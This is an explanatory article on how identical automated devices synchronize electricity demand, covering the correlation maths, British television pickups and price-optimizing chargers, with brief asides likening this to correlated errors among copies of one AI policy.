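# Synchronized device fleets and correlated behavior among copies of one AI policy

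## Load diversity and what correlation does to it

Load diversity is the spread in when electrical devices draw power. Kettles, fridges and car chargers across a town run at different times, so the town's peak demand is far below the sum of its devices' individual peaks, and electricity companies build cables and transformers for the lower figure. Automatic control can remove that spread. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) cites an earlier study of one South Australian feeder, a medium-voltage line that supplies 2,059 homes and 60 businesses. In that study, a fleet of 1,000 electric cars peaks at 871 kW under a flat tariff, with each car charging as soon as it gets home, but at 3,688 kW when electricity becomes cheaper at around 1 a.m. and timers are set to that hour.

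All the timers work as intended. The cars need no more energy than before, and their owners pay the cheaper rate. The peak more than quadruples because 1,000 devices follow the same instruction and use the same clock.

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A timer's one-line instruction is a very small policy, and a large language model that runs an assistant is a much larger one, with billions of learned numbers. A copy is one of many running instances of the same policy, each with its own inputs and history. A shared signal is information that many agents receive at about the same time, such as a price, a clock time, a frequency reading or a news item. The question of what happens when many copies of one policy act on a shared signal comes up with chargers, trading programs and AI agents. Power engineers can measure the answer in kilowatts,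 and their version of the question needs only a little background.

### Reserves and coincident peaks

A power grid stores almost no energy of its own, so generators must produce what consumers draw, second by second. The frequency of the alternating current reflects this balance. As Nardelli and Kühnlenz explain in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017), European grids run at a nominal 50 Hz; the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and every appliance in one interconnected region experiences the same frequency at the same time. Operators forecast demand and cover forecast errors with reserves, which are power stations and batteries that can change their output at short notice. Reserves can cover an imbalance of a certain size, such as the sudden loss of a large power station. If ten thousand households each use a little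 more or less than expected, most of the deviations cancel and operators need little of the reserve, but if all ten thousand deviate in the same direction at the same minute, the deviations add up.

Wires and transformers have a separate limit, because they overheat when the load on them stays too high. Planners size them for the coincident peak, the highest total load that the connected customers reach together. Course notes from Iowa State University give an example of four customers on one transformer. Their combined demand, calculated for each 15-minute interval of the day, peaks at 16.16 kW at 17:30. The coincidence factor is the group's maximum demand divided by the sum of each customer's own maximum, whenever in the day it occurred. It cannot exceed 1, and a lower factor means the group has more diversity.

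In a simpler example from Electrical Engineering Portal, a trade site, five houses each peak at 5 kW and their shared feeder peaks at 20 kW, which gives a factor of 20/25, or 0.8. The site calls this the diversity factor. Strictly, that term means the reciprocal, 1.25, but engineers use it for both, so readers have to check whether the figure is above or below 1.

Charging data show how much pooling reduces the peak load per charger. *Aggregate Peak EV Charging Demand* (2024) drew random groups of charge points from a set of recorded sessions, ranging from a single charge point to 1,024, with 100 draws at each size. A single charge point could reach 23 kW. The annual peak per charge point fell as the groups grew, steeply at first and then more slowly. A network owner who knows this curve can serve a thousand chargers with a fraction of the network capacity that a thousand separate peaks would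 need, provided that drivers keep deciding independently when to plug in. This condition matters more for cars than for most household equipment. An electric car can by itself draw twice the peak load of a typical home, according to Akhilesh Ramakrishnan of the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, quoted in KVIA's *This tech could keep EVs from stressing the grid* (2026).

### The variance of a correlated fleet

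Pooling works because independent deviations cancel, and a short derivation shows how quickly correlation stops them. Take N loads. Each has variance s², so its typical deviation from its own mean is s. Each pair has correlation r, a number that is 0 when two loads vary independently and 1 when they rise and fall in step. The variance of a total equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance r s², which gives

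Variance of the total = N s² + N(N − 1) r s² = N s² [1 + (N − 1) r].

In a fleet of N devices, the variance in total load from independent behavior grows in proportion to N, while the variance from shared behavior grows roughly with the square of N. The shared part is therefore larger in a large fleet, even when the correlation r between devices is small.

The same result becomes easier to picture as a head count. The average of the N loads has variance s² [1 + (N − 1) r] / N. The average of M independent loads has variance s² / M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent agents, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated population:

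Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) r].

This equals N when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For any r above zero, it approaches but never exceeds 1/r as N grows.

A fleet of 10,000 car chargers of 7 kW, each on with probability 0.1, has a mean load of 7 MW. A single charger's load has a standard deviation of 7 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 2.1 kW, and the formula then gives the standard deviation of the fleet's load.

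| Correlation r | Standard deviation of fleet load | Effective number of independent chargers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 MW | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.70 MW | 909 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 MW | 99 |
| 0.05 | 4.7 MW | 20 |
| 1 | 21 MW | 1 |

The mean is 7 MW in every row, so the rows can't be told apart by the fleet's monthly energy use alone. A planner who allows three standard deviations above the mean would provide about 7.6 MW for the independent fleet and 21 MW at r = 0.05. For the fleet that acts as one, the same rule gives 70 MW, the load with every charger running at once.

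A correlation of 0.05 is negligible between two particular chargers, but it gives the fleet's total load the same variance as twenty independent timers that each switch a block of 500 cars. Doubling the fleet to 20,000 cars leaves the effective number at 20. Even a correlation of one in ten thousand doubles the variance of the original 10,000-car fleet, compared with no correlation. An engineer would have to look at the total load to find a correlation that small, because comparing chargers in pairs would not reveal it.

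In real fleets, r varies from pair to pair. Cars on the same tariff move together more than cars on different tariffs. If the loads have equal variances, the formula stays exact when r is the average over all pairs, so one tightly correlated group in a loosely correlated population can determine the result. A more serious limitation is that variance measures how widely the total spreads but not the shape of the spread. Two fleets can share the 4.7 MW figure even if one drifts gradually around its mean and the other stays constant for weeks and then jumps. The same limitation applies to the effective numbers that researchers have estimated for the advice AI systems give, which also describe an average spread.

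### Where the correlation comes from

Devices running the same policy become correlated only when they respond to something in common. Two fridges with identical thermostats run their compressors at unrelated times, because people open the doors at different moments and put in different amounts of warm food. Suppose the copies share a signal, and their other inputs are independent once that signal is known. Two copies then vary together only as far as their average behaviour shifts with the signal, and their correlation r equals the share of one device's variance that the signal explains.

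Even a small correlation can make the chargers' total load swing widely. Suppose the price is high half the time and low half the time, and each charger is on with probability 3.3% at the high price and 16.7% at the low one. The average is still 10%, and r is 0.05. Five in six chargers are off even at the low price, but the fleet's load swings between about 2.3 and 11.7 MW, and the effective number is 20.

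Chargers that run copies of one price-seeking policy all respond to a price change in the same direction. If some were set to charge when prices are low and others to follow the output of the owner's roof panels, a price change would move them by different amounts and part of the movement would cancel.

Designers of automatic appliances mostly use two signals, frequency and price, which work on different timescales. Frequency is a physical measurement that reaches every appliance in real time, so a fridge can postpone its cooling cycle the moment the reading falls too low. Nardelli and Kühnlenz point out that the market constructs price from predictions of supply and demand for a whole period, generally an hour. Frequency can therefore synchronize devices to the second, while price synchronizes them at the boundaries between periods.

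A clock can synchronize loads without a communication link. Since 1 July 2026 the larger electricity retailers in New South Wales, South Australia and South East Queensland have had to offer households a plan with three free hours of power in the middle of the day, according to PV Tech's *Australia launches Solar Sharer Offer*. The Energy Innovation Toolkit, a government website, lists the hours as 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New South Wales and South East Queensland and noon to 3 p.m. in South Australia, fixed in local time all year. Victoria added a similar offer on 1 October. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Solar Sharer Offer fact sheet* (2026) justifies the offer on the grounds that moving consumption out of peak periods smooths demand. Two weeks after the Victorian start, Vorrath (2026), in *Stunning example of market working*, reported a major spike in midday demand as households charged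 cars and batteries and ran appliances. The plan caps free power at 24 kWh a day, but the cap does little to spread the load, because a 7 kW charger running for the whole window uses only 21 kWh.

Grid frequency deviates at regular clock times even where nobody offers free power. Nardelli and Kühnlenz averaged the German grid frequency for each second of the day over more than a year. If the deviations had no common timing, the average would stay near 50 Hz. Instead, it spikes on every full hour and, to a lesser extent, on every quarter hour, which are the time steps of the electricity market.

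The last source of correlation, which is harder to see from outside, is a shared internal state. Copies that all have an empty battery or a cold tank respond alike to a trigger that would normally have drawn different responses. During a power cut, every water heater cools and every freezer warms, so they all run together when the supply returns. Engineers call this a cold start, and Electrical Engineering Portal uses it to show how the coincidence factor climbs toward 1. The houses and appliances are the same as the day before, but the outage has erased the differences in their recent histories that produced the diversity.

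### Why ordinary days understate the correlation

A shared price can align devices' internal states just as an outage can, but less noticeably. In *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) simulated many households that each had a home battery and faced the same hourly price. Each household had its own random demand, averaging 0.5 kW. A controller charged the battery whenever the price fell below a limit, which rose as the battery emptied. In one example, the controller would pay twice as much with an empty battery as with a full one. The researchers tuned the settings to minimize a single household's costs and gave every household the same settings.

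Without batteries, individual demand fluctuated strongly but the total varied little. Its relative spread shrank as 1/√N, as the formula gives for r = 0, and the total never exceeded twice its average. With batteries, the total load had a bathtub-shaped distribution, with peaks at zero and at the maximum. At the upper peak, every household drew its own demand plus the full charging rate. In the simulated case with 2 kW charging, that came to 2.5 kW per home, five times the average.

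These peaks came in particular when the price dropped after a long period of high prices had emptied every battery, and not always when prices were lowest. Just before such a drop, the price is still above each household's limit, so under the control rule a household with an empty battery buys exactly what it is using. Total demand is then a sum of independent household demands, as smooth as if nobody owned a battery. An operator who computed a correlation from those hours would find it near zero, even though one change in price would start every battery charging.

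If the 10,000 chargers behave independently in 999 hours out of 1,000 and all switch on together in the remaining hour, which arrives at random, an engineer who records 30 days has about an even chance of missing every such hour and reporting r = 0. A record of many years would give r of about 0.009 and an effective number near 110. Those figures are correct as long-run averages but useless for the hour in which the load is 70 MW, some thirty standard deviations above the mean. If the estimate uses only hours that follow a long expensive spell, and in half of those the price drops and switches every charger on, r is 0.82 and the effective number is 1.2. The estimates differ only because the trigger occurs more often in some sets of hours than in others, since the devices and the policy are the same throughout.

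Larger batteries make it even harder to estimate peaks from past data. Han and colleagues found that extreme peaks became possible once battery capacity passed a threshold, and that adding capacity beyond it made them rarer but larger. Their model probably overstates how sharp the peaks would be in a real district, since it gives every home the same battery and settings, allows no forecasting, and uses a price that does not react to what the households buy. Mixed equipment would make the peaks less sharp, but it would not help an engineer estimate them from calm hours alone.

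### Crowding and common error

Devices that raise their demand together can sometimes help a grid. Australia has more than 4.3 million rooftop solar installations, according to PV Tech, and around noon on clear days they produce more electricity than people use, so a midday surge in demand uses power that would otherwise be wasted. Whether the surge does harm depends on what else shares the wires. A street transformer can reach its limit even while the state as a whole has surplus solar power.

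Crowding is harm that arises because many agents take the same action on a resource of limited capacity, even if the action would be right for one of them alone. The 1 a.m. timers are a clear example. A common error is a mistake that many agents share, and it does harm whether or not they compete for anything. If a software update made every one of those timers stop charging at half full, a thousand owners would wake to half-charged cars, and each would have the same problem even if theirs were the only electric car in South Australia. A practical way to distinguish the two is to check whether the action would still do harm if only one agent took it.

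Crowding depends on how many devices act alike, often with a sharp threshold. Nardelli and Kühnlenz give the example of appliances that avoid the expensive evening hours. If 1% of appliances do so, the evening peak falls and fewer reserve plants have to run. If 10% do, they may create a new peak just after prices drop. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by recalculating the sessions of a charging pilot as if each car had waited for a cheap rate at midnight. With a modest number of cars, the median load stayed under the existing peak of 120 kW. With more, the cheap rate would probably fail to hold the peak down and might raise it, even though each driver's choice would be just as sensible.

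Correlation also affects the two harms differently. If the 10,000 chargers share equipment that can carry 10 MW and run independently, that limit lies 14 standard deviations above their mean load and the fleet will never reach it. If they all run at the same times, they exceed it by 60 MW in one hour out of ten, so correlation creates the harm. If 10,000 copies of a program each give a wrong answer with probability 0.1, the expected number of wrong answers is 1,000 whatever the correlation. Correlation therefore leaves the average harm unchanged but concentrates it. If the copies always err together, they are all wrong a tenth of the time. Correlation also removes the safeguard of majority voting. A majority vote among independent copies would almost never be wrong, while a vote among copies that always err together is wrong as often as a single copy. The value of asking a second language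 model therefore depends on how far its errors coincide with those of the first, which researchers have measured for different models.

A remedy for one of these harms may do nothing for the other. Starting each timer after a random wait of up to a few hours would flatten the 1 a.m. peak and still leave every driver with a full battery by morning. It would not fix the faulty update, because the cars would still stop charging at half full, only at different times. Some failures cause both harms. If a broken price feed shows free electricity at six in the evening, every charger that relies on it will wrongly start charging, and together they will add to the highest demand of the day. A random delay would reduce that surge, but the owners would still pay evening rates for power they believed was free.

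## Television pickup: synchronized people and the operators who forecast them

A popular broadcast can synchronize electricity use in millions of homes that have no automatic controls. Engineers call this a television pickup, a rapid rise in national demand when a programme pauses or ends and its viewers all get up. British grid operators have forecast pickups for decades, and their methods show what an operator needs to know to serve a synchronized load.

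### How a broadcast collects and releases demand

Viewers of a close match put off small jobs until the next break. Then they boil kettles, switch on lights and open fridges, whose compressors run longer afterwards to remove the warm air. They also flush toilets, as the National Energy System Operator (NESO) points out, and water companies use electric pumps to replace the water. NESO has balanced electricity supply and demand in Great Britain since 2024, when it took over from National Grid ESO, a subsidiary of the network company National Grid.

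A British kettle draws up to 3 kW, far more than a lamp or a fridge, but only for a few minutes. Suppose five million viewers each boil a 3 kW kettle for three minutes. If they start at random times over two hours, about 125,000 kettles are on at any moment and draw 375 MW. If they all wait for a 15-minute interval and spread their starts evenly across it, a million kettles are on at once and draw 3,000 MW. The kettles use the same total energy in both cases, but the broadcast concentrates that use in an eighth of the time, so the load is eight times as high.

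Electricity demand usually falls while people watch. By half-time in the 2026 World Cup quarter-final between England and Norway, demand had dropped by 2.8% in Great Britain and 2.9% in Norway, according to NESO figures quoted in RenewEconomy's *Graph of the Day*. The fall is much larger in Argentina, where a match also interrupts work in shops and factories. Infobae's *Se repitió la “W” en el consumo de energía eléctrica* (2026) reports that demand there during the semi-final against England on 15 July 2026 fell from about 18,500 to 16,500 MW in the first half and recovered briefly at half-time. It then fell to about 16,000 MW before rising again after the final whistle.

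Demand falls more gradually before a match than it rises at half-time, because people settle down to watch at different times but get up at the same whistle. pv magazine's *Argentina's electricity demand fell by 1,700 MW during World Cup semifinal* (2026) reports an analysis by CAMMESA, the Argentine operator, in which demand had already dropped by around 1,500 MW in the 75 minutes before kick-off. At half-time it climbed by almost 1,000 MW in six minutes, according to i24NEWS's *המשחק שכמעט השבית את רשת החשמל של ארגנטינה* (2026).

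### Records and the 2026 World Cup

The record television pickup dates from 4 July 1990, when England lost a World Cup semi-final to West Germany on penalties. Demand rose by 2,800 MW after the shoot-out, which NESO (2026) equates to more than a million kettles, or roughly one for every twenty British homes at the time. NESO gives only 600 MW for the 1966 final, though some trade pages attribute the record to that match.

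For the Euro 2020 final between England and Italy in July 2021, National Grid ESO's *It’s coming ohm* forecast a half-time pickup of about 2,000 MW. The actual pickup was about 1,800 MW. Recent pickups have mostly been smaller.

| Date | Broadcast and moment | Pickup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | World Cup final, end of match | 600 MW | NESO |
| July 1990 | World Cup semi-final, after penalties | 2,800 MW | NESO |
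| April 2001 | *EastEnders*, "Who shot Phil?" episode | 2,290 MW | National Grid ESO |
| November 2019 | Rugby World Cup final, half-time | 1,350 MW | National Grid ESO |
| July 2021 | Euro 2020 semi-final, half-time | 1,400 MW | National Grid ESO |
| December 2022 | World Cup quarter-final, half-time | 914 MW | NESO |
| July 2024 | Euro 2024 final, half-time | 1,300 MW | NESO |
| July 2026 | World Cup quarter-final, before extra time | 612 MW | RenewEconomy |

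These figures are only roughly comparable, because the measured size of a pickup depends on where the measurement starts and how demand would have changed anyway. The operator's lists give both 1,600 MW and 760 MW for the royal wedding of 2011, with the lower figure covering only the appearance on the balcony.

Before the 2026 World Cup, NESO expected a pickup of around 600 MW at each England and Scotland group match and up to 800 MW at England's opener against Croatia, with larger ones if the teams advanced. The pickups during the quarter-final against Norway were smaller than expected. RenewEconomy reports that Alex Albinski, an Oxford student and energy market analyst, matched NESO's minute-by-minute demand data to events on the pitch and found rises of 290 MW at the first hydration break, 269 MW at half-time, 119 MW at the second hydration break and 612 MW just before extra time. The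 match started late on a Saturday evening, when fewer people want tea. The hydration breaks probably also spread out demand by giving viewers two more chances to get up, so fewer waited for half-time.

Demand seems to rise more sharply during a short break in play than at the end of a match. At the Euro 2024 final, it jumped by 1,300 MW at half-time but by only 510 MW in the half hour or so after the 90th minute, according to Current News' *Energy demand saw rapid 1300MW pick up during Euro 2024 football final*. In Argentina, demand took about half an hour to rise by 1,500 MW after the semi-final, much more slowly than at half-time. During a break, viewers all have to use the same few minutes before play restarts, whereas after a match they can stay for the interviews. But when England beat Germany at Euro 2020, the pickup was about 1,000 MW at half-time and 1,600 MW after full time, according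 to NESO, and the 1990 record also came at the end of a match.

Television pickup also occurs outside Britain, although writers often treat it as a British peculiarity because of the kettles. The Argentine figures show this, and Energy Connects' *England’s World Cup Opener Is Set to Cause Power Spike* (2026) reports a 500 MW jump in French demand at half-time in a World Cup quarter-final.

### From the television schedule to the power station

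Forecasters begin with the television schedule and records of earlier events. In Britain they have used a program that compares the day with the same periods in the previous five years, and they have followed soap-opera plots because more people watch important episodes. CAMMESA has tracked the effect since the 2022 World Cup and writes a technical report before and after each match of the national team. Before the 2026 semi-final, it made a bet with NESO that required the losing country's operator to write a report comparing how demand had reacted (Maza, 2026, *La apuesta que deberá pagar un organismo del Gobierno británico*). England lost 2–1, so NESO had to write the report.

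Operators next estimate how many people will watch at home. When England won the Rugby World Cup final in 2003, demand rose by 2,110 MW at half-time. For the 2015 final, between Australia and New Zealand, National Grid (2015) forecast a rise of only 650 MW. No British team was playing, and the match fell on Halloween, when many families would be out. Halloween had lowered demand by 1,500 MW the year before.

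Weather and time of day change both the underlying demand and the surge. Viewers switch on more lights during a break on a dark evening than on a bright one. NESO expected Scotland's late-night group matches in 2026 to raise demand by no more than 200 MW, well below its general figure for group matches.

Forecasters then draw a minute-by-minute demand curve for the day and place the surge at the expected time of the break. A knockout match needs several curves because it can end after 90 minutes, after extra time or after penalties. For one match between England and Germany, National Grid ESO forecast a spike of 900 MW and a pickup of 500 MW at full time, and also stayed ready for penalties.

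Once it has the curve, the control room arranges reserves. At the 1 July 2026 session of its *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026), a regular briefing for the electricity industry, NESO listed special events, weather and uncertain demand among the factors that decide how much reserve it holds. It compares expected supply with expected demand seven days, four days and one day ahead, and again during the day. If the forecast shows a surge, it can pay power stations to stand by, and it buys extra power at short notice through a marketplace called the Balancing Mechanism. CAMMESA also schedules no maintenance during matches, so that every high-voltage line is in service. It has some hydroelectric plants pump water uphill beforehand to store energy for the sudden rise in demand.

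Finally, a controller watches the broadcast live to time the response, because stoppage time can delay the break by several minutes and generators that start too early or too late disturb the grid's frequency. Dinorwig, a pumped-storage station in Wales that releases water from an upper reservoir through its turbines, can reach 1,320 MW in about 12 seconds, so the controller can wait for the whistle. Batteries can respond even faster. Fossil-fuel stations may need half an hour to start, but they can take over if demand stays high, conserving Dinorwig's water.

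The forecasts do not have to be exact, because the reserves already have to cover the loss of a large power station. National Grid predicted a pickup of 500 MW for half-time of England's match against Tunisia in 2018 and measured 600 MW, according to Networks' *National Grid experience 600MW ‘pick up’ during England’s World Cup opener* (2018). That 100 MW error, and the error of about 200 MW at the Euro 2020 final, are small compared with the loss of a large station. For example, the gas-fired station Keadby 2 was producing 802 MW when it failed on 12 June 2026, according to the 24 June session of NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026).

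### Applause, an eclipse and streaming

People can act together without watching television. During the 2020 lockdowns, people across Britain stood at their doors at 8 p.m. on Thursdays to applaud health workers in a ritual called Clap for Carers. Afterwards they went inside and probably switched on lights and kettles, and on one of those evenings NESO's predecessor saw demand jump by 800 MW. A forecaster using only television listings would have missed the jump, but the time of the applause was widely known. The solar eclipse of 11 August 1999 caused a rise of about 3,000 MW, larger than the rise caused by the 1990 semi-final, as people returned to work and put kettles on. Astronomers had calculated the time of the eclipse long before, and the operator had enough plant ready.

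Broadcasts now synchronize fewer people. In 2001, a soap opera could produce a pickup of more than 2,000 MW because nearly everyone who followed it watched at the same time. Gavin Brown, then acting head of the national control room, explained in 2021 that viewers also use the internet, satellite and on-demand services, so "there isn’t one single “end time” anymore". People who start an episode at different times also make tea at different times. National Grid ESO's *The 'lockdown effect' on TV viewing habits and the electricity grid* (2020) describes how the lockdown partly reversed this trend. More people were at home, and demand rose by 500 to 600 MW after the Queen's televised address that April.

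Live sport has kept more of its simultaneous audience than other programmes have, because people want to see a goal when it happens. Streaming a match still synchronizes its viewers, but those who watch while travelling add to the load on mobile networks rather than to the half-time demand for electricity to boil kettles. When England played DR Congo at 5 p.m. on 1 July 2026, many people watched on the way home from work. LBC's *Mobile networks record biggest ever spikes as commuters stream England kick-off* reports record traffic on EE and O2.

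### Why half-time is manageable

Four conditions make television pickup manageable, and an automated fleet can lose each of them.

The first advantage is that the timing is public. Broadcasters publish their schedules, and any changes are public too. Roseveare (2026), in *BT sees 1,398% increase in BBC iPlayer traffic for England v Mexico*, reports that thunderstorms moved the start of England's match against Mexico in July 2026 from 1 a.m. to 2 a.m. A controller could learn of the delay as easily as any fan. Operators keep this advantage with car chargers that start at a fixed tariff hour, but lose it with chargers that follow a live price or a frequency reading, because nobody can look up next week's sudden price drop. If the market publishes prices a day ahead, the operator at least knows when the cheap hours will be.

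Television pickups are also limited in size and duration. The largest in sixty years was 2,800 MW, and a kettle switches itself off after a few minutes. A device fleet's maximum demand rises with every sale, and a software update can change overnight how many devices take part. A million 7 kW home chargers would draw 7,000 MW if they all started together, two and a half times the television record, and could continue for hours. Operators cannot use records of past matches to predict what share of the chargers will respond.

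People also respond at different times. Some viewers leave before the whistle, others wait for the replay, and families queue for the bathroom. In the earlier example, the five million kettles reach 3,000 MW because their starts are spread over 15 minutes. If they all started in the same second, they would draw 15,000 MW. Controllers with accurate clocks can start within a second of one another, so an automated fleet loses this spread unless its designers add random waits.

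Finally, the rise in demand does not affect the event that triggers it. The timing of a break in a match does not depend on electricity demand, so the forecaster can treat it as given. The same is true of timers set to a fixed hour, but generally not of fleets that react to a live price or to grid frequency. If enough chargers start because power is cheap, their demand raises the price, which then affects the chargers' next decisions.

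Even if the operator knows when a surge in demand will come, a plant such as Dinorwig balances supply and demand only at the national level and does not relieve an overloaded street transformer.

Operators already see sudden changes in national demand that they cannot predict from a schedule. At 7 p.m. on 12 June 2026, national demand in Britain rose by about 2,000 MW in around five minutes, two and a half times the pickup that NESO forecast for the Croatia match five days later. Controllers called on batteries and all the additional machines they had. NESO described the event in its 24 June session without naming a cause. Its measure of national demand counts only what the transmission network supplies, so generators or batteries switching off on local networks would look the same as homes switching on. In the same session, NESO said that unexpected movements were increasingly pushing frequency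 outside its operating range of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. It was buying 200 to 400 MW more of a fast-acting reserve while it looked for the reason. An operator needs extra reserve for a football match only around the breaks, but it has to hold reserve all day for a surge whose timing it cannot predict.

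## How identical controllers choose the same hour

Chargers on a variable tariff can synchronize without any broadcast or public event. They all receive the same prices for the next day, and each calculates the cheapest time to run, so they tend to choose the same time.

### One charger's calculation

Take a car that plugs in at 9 p.m., has to be ready by 7 a.m. and needs 14 kWh from a 7 kW charger. Its controller has a list of ten hourly prices. It sorts the hours from cheapest to dearest, schedules full power in the cheapest hour, does the same in the next cheapest, and stops there because two hours at 7 kW supply the 14 kWh. In mathematical terms, if p₁ to p₁₀ are the prices and x₁ to x₁₀ the charging power in each hour, the controller minimizes

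p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₁₀x₁₀,

where each x lies between 0 and 7 kW and the ten values add up to 14.

The controller treats prices as fixed in this calculation. Economists call such a buyer a price-taker, because it acts as if its own purchase could not move the price. This assumption is accurate for a single car, since 7 kW is far too little to change a national electricity price.

When the price within each hour is fixed, the seventh kilowatt costs as much as the first, so the controller gains nothing by spreading its charging over several hours. It charges at full power in the cheapest hours and not at all in the rest. The order of the prices determines the schedule, regardless of how much they differ.

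If each extra kilowatt the car drew raised its marginal cost of charging by 1 penny per kWh, the controller would shift more charging to the cheaper hours as the price gap grew. If two of the ten hours were cheaper by 0.1 pence per kWh, it would draw 1.48 kW in those two and 1.38 kW in the other eight. If they were cheaper by 10 pence, it would charge only in those two. But under an ordinary electricity bill, the marginal cost doesn't rise with the car's own power.

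### The same calculation in 100,000 cars

If 100,000 cars with the same need and the same ten hours to charge run this calculation, they all pick the same two hours and draw 700 MW. If their charging were spread evenly over the ten hours, they would draw 140 MW and receive the same 1,400 MWh.

Charging in the two cheapest hours saves each owner £1.40 if the other hours cost 10 pence per kWh more. If the other hours cost only 0.1 pence more, the saving is 1.4 pence, but the fleet still draws 700 MW. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, describes the same behavior in identical home batteries, which all move to an hour that is only marginally cheaper. Devices may also start at the same moment within the chosen hour. Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Flexible Demand*, expect that automated dishwashers that select the cheapest hour will switch on in the same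 second.

*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the effect on local equipment. It describes a detailed simulation of a German village network with 99 connections behind one transformer. In the main case, 30% of the connections had an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels. In the winter week, the cars made the same trips and charged the same amount of energy under every strategy.

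| How the devices run | Highest transformer load, % of rating |
|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 37.9 |
| Each car starts at its own random time in the evening | 78.5 |
| All cars start at 6 p.m., or on arrival if later | 137.6 |
| Each car and heat pump minimizes its own cost | 253.2 |

The cheap period lasted several hours, but the optimized devices ran at full power in the same few quarter-hours. When the researchers repeated the winter case using prices from every winter week between 2022 and 2025, the peak stayed between 249% and 263% of the rating.

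Part of that peak comes from the heat pumps, which the researchers deliberately made powerful enough to refill their heat stores in about 20 minutes. With cars alone, cost minimization produced a peak of 143%, not far above the 127% when all cars started charging at 6 p.m. The difference grew with the number of cars. When 90% of the connections had one, the peak was 478% with cost minimization and 369% with the 6 p.m. start, compared with 152% for random start times.

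The researchers also tested a grid fee that was lower between midnight and 6 a.m. and higher in the evening. With the fee, the weekly peak fell in the low-fee period in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without it, and the peak was always at least 89.8% as high as it was without the fee. The fee changed which hour was cheapest, but the devices still all ran in the cheapest hour.

### Small price movements and large demand spikes

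Buyers with different price limits can still buy at the same time. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million buyers with flexible tasks such as washing, each with its own highest acceptable price. A buyer used power whenever the price was at or below this limit, and its limit then dropped to a random lower value because the task was done. In each step without a purchase, the limit had a one in a thousand chance of rising to a random higher value, which represented a growing need.

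The price averaged 1, with a standard deviation of one sixth. About 979 of the million buyers used power in an average step, but demand sometimes rose to more than a hundred times that level, or roughly one buyer in ten. While prices stayed near their average, few buyers bought, and a growing number became willing to buy at a fairly low price. When the price next dipped sharply, they all bought at once. Prices below 0.5 occurred in only 0.14% of steps but accounted for 16% of power used.

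Narrowing the price fluctuations to a standard deviation of one twentieth did not help. The distribution of demand looked very similar because buyers' limits had adjusted to the smaller range. The strategy also worked for the buyers, who paid 0.65 on average.

The factor of a hundred depends on how rarely these buyers use power. When they bought about once in a hundred steps instead of once in a thousand, the largest peaks fell to somewhat less than a hundred times the average. A car fleet's peak is limited to a much smaller multiple. The 100,000 cars average 58 MW over a full day and can draw at most 700 MW, 12 times the average, whatever the price pattern. The model also lets buyers wait indefinitely.

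Han and colleagues simulated home batteries, which are closer to real equipment, and found peaks of five times average demand. In their simplest controller, the battery charged whenever the price fell below a fixed limit. When they varied that limit, a household's costs were lowest at the setting where its purchases fluctuated most. Tuning the controller to minimize the owner's bill therefore also makes the household's load as uneven as possible. The owner has good reason to accept this, because a tuned controller with a 40 kWh battery cut average costs by about two thirds or more.

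The speed of price changes also affects the peaks. When the simulated price moved slowly, expensive periods outlasted the batteries, so households had to buy power as they used it. Extreme peaks became rare, but so did savings. So the peaks are most likely under the price patterns that make a battery most useful to its owner.

### How many price-followers it takes

The shares of 1% and 10% in Nardelli and Kühnlenz's example of appliances avoiding the evening peak are illustrative, but simulations of specific devices give thresholds of a similar size. *Smart charging without rebound peaks*, also by Hirth, reviews 44 studies of electric cars that respond to prices and concludes that 20% of households owning such a car is enough to create a new peak, and often far fewer are enough. In its own simulation of 100 German households with fixed prices, peak demand exceeded its old level once 5–10%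 of households charged their cars according to price. For home batteries, Hirth puts the threshold at 15–20%.

These thresholds are low because each charger draws a lot of power. The 100 households had a peak of 143 kW before the price-following cars arrived, and thirteen 11 kW chargers running together draw the same amount. The households also use some power at night, so fewer than thirteen cars can charge at once without exceeding that peak. Below the threshold, price-following cars slightly reduce the peak, because they charge when other demand is low.

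An operator cannot count on people to stop joining once the threshold has passed. Kühnlenz and colleagues simulated a market in which suppliers buy power a day ahead to meet forecast demand. Flexible users then shift their consumption in response to prices, and the suppliers must correct the difference at higher cost. A small share of flexible users lowered the total cost of electricity, while a large share raised it steeply. Flexible users always paid less than everyone else, so each household still had a reason to become one. The model uses simplified daily demand curves, and the researchers do not claim it can predict a safe share.

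Most studies of such peaks assume, as the controller does, that its purchases do not affect the price. Of the 38 simulations in the review, 34 fixed prices in advance. This is a serious limitation for a fleet of millions of cars, because their charging raises the wholesale price in the cheap hours until neighboring hours cost the same. Cars then charge at lower power for longer. When half of the 100 households had a price-following car, the peak rose by 260% with fixed prices but by only 5% when the price responded, after an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars used.

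The smaller figure holds only if electricity retailers anticipate how their customers' cars will respond and include this in their bids. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* cites anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. If they correct their forecasts only after seeing the response, the fleet can oscillate between hours. The cars must also be spread across the country. When only a quarter of local networks had them, the peak in those networks rose by about three quarters even with responsive prices, because demand in a few areas hardly affects a national market.

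Five of the six field studies in the review also found new peaks, one of them under only one version of its tariff. Hirth also lists a 2026 British trial by Lopez Garcia and colleagues, in which 708 low-income homes had batteries and a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The homes' average grid demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before they had batteries. The tariff fixed the cheap hours in advance, so the price could not rise during the night to spread out the charging.

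### A common schedule without a price

Smart thermostats can synchronize heating even when nobody is trying to save money by heating at cheaper hours. Many let a house cool overnight and warm it again in the morning. Homes that keep the same default schedule start heating at the same time, and all of them have to replace the heat they lost overnight.

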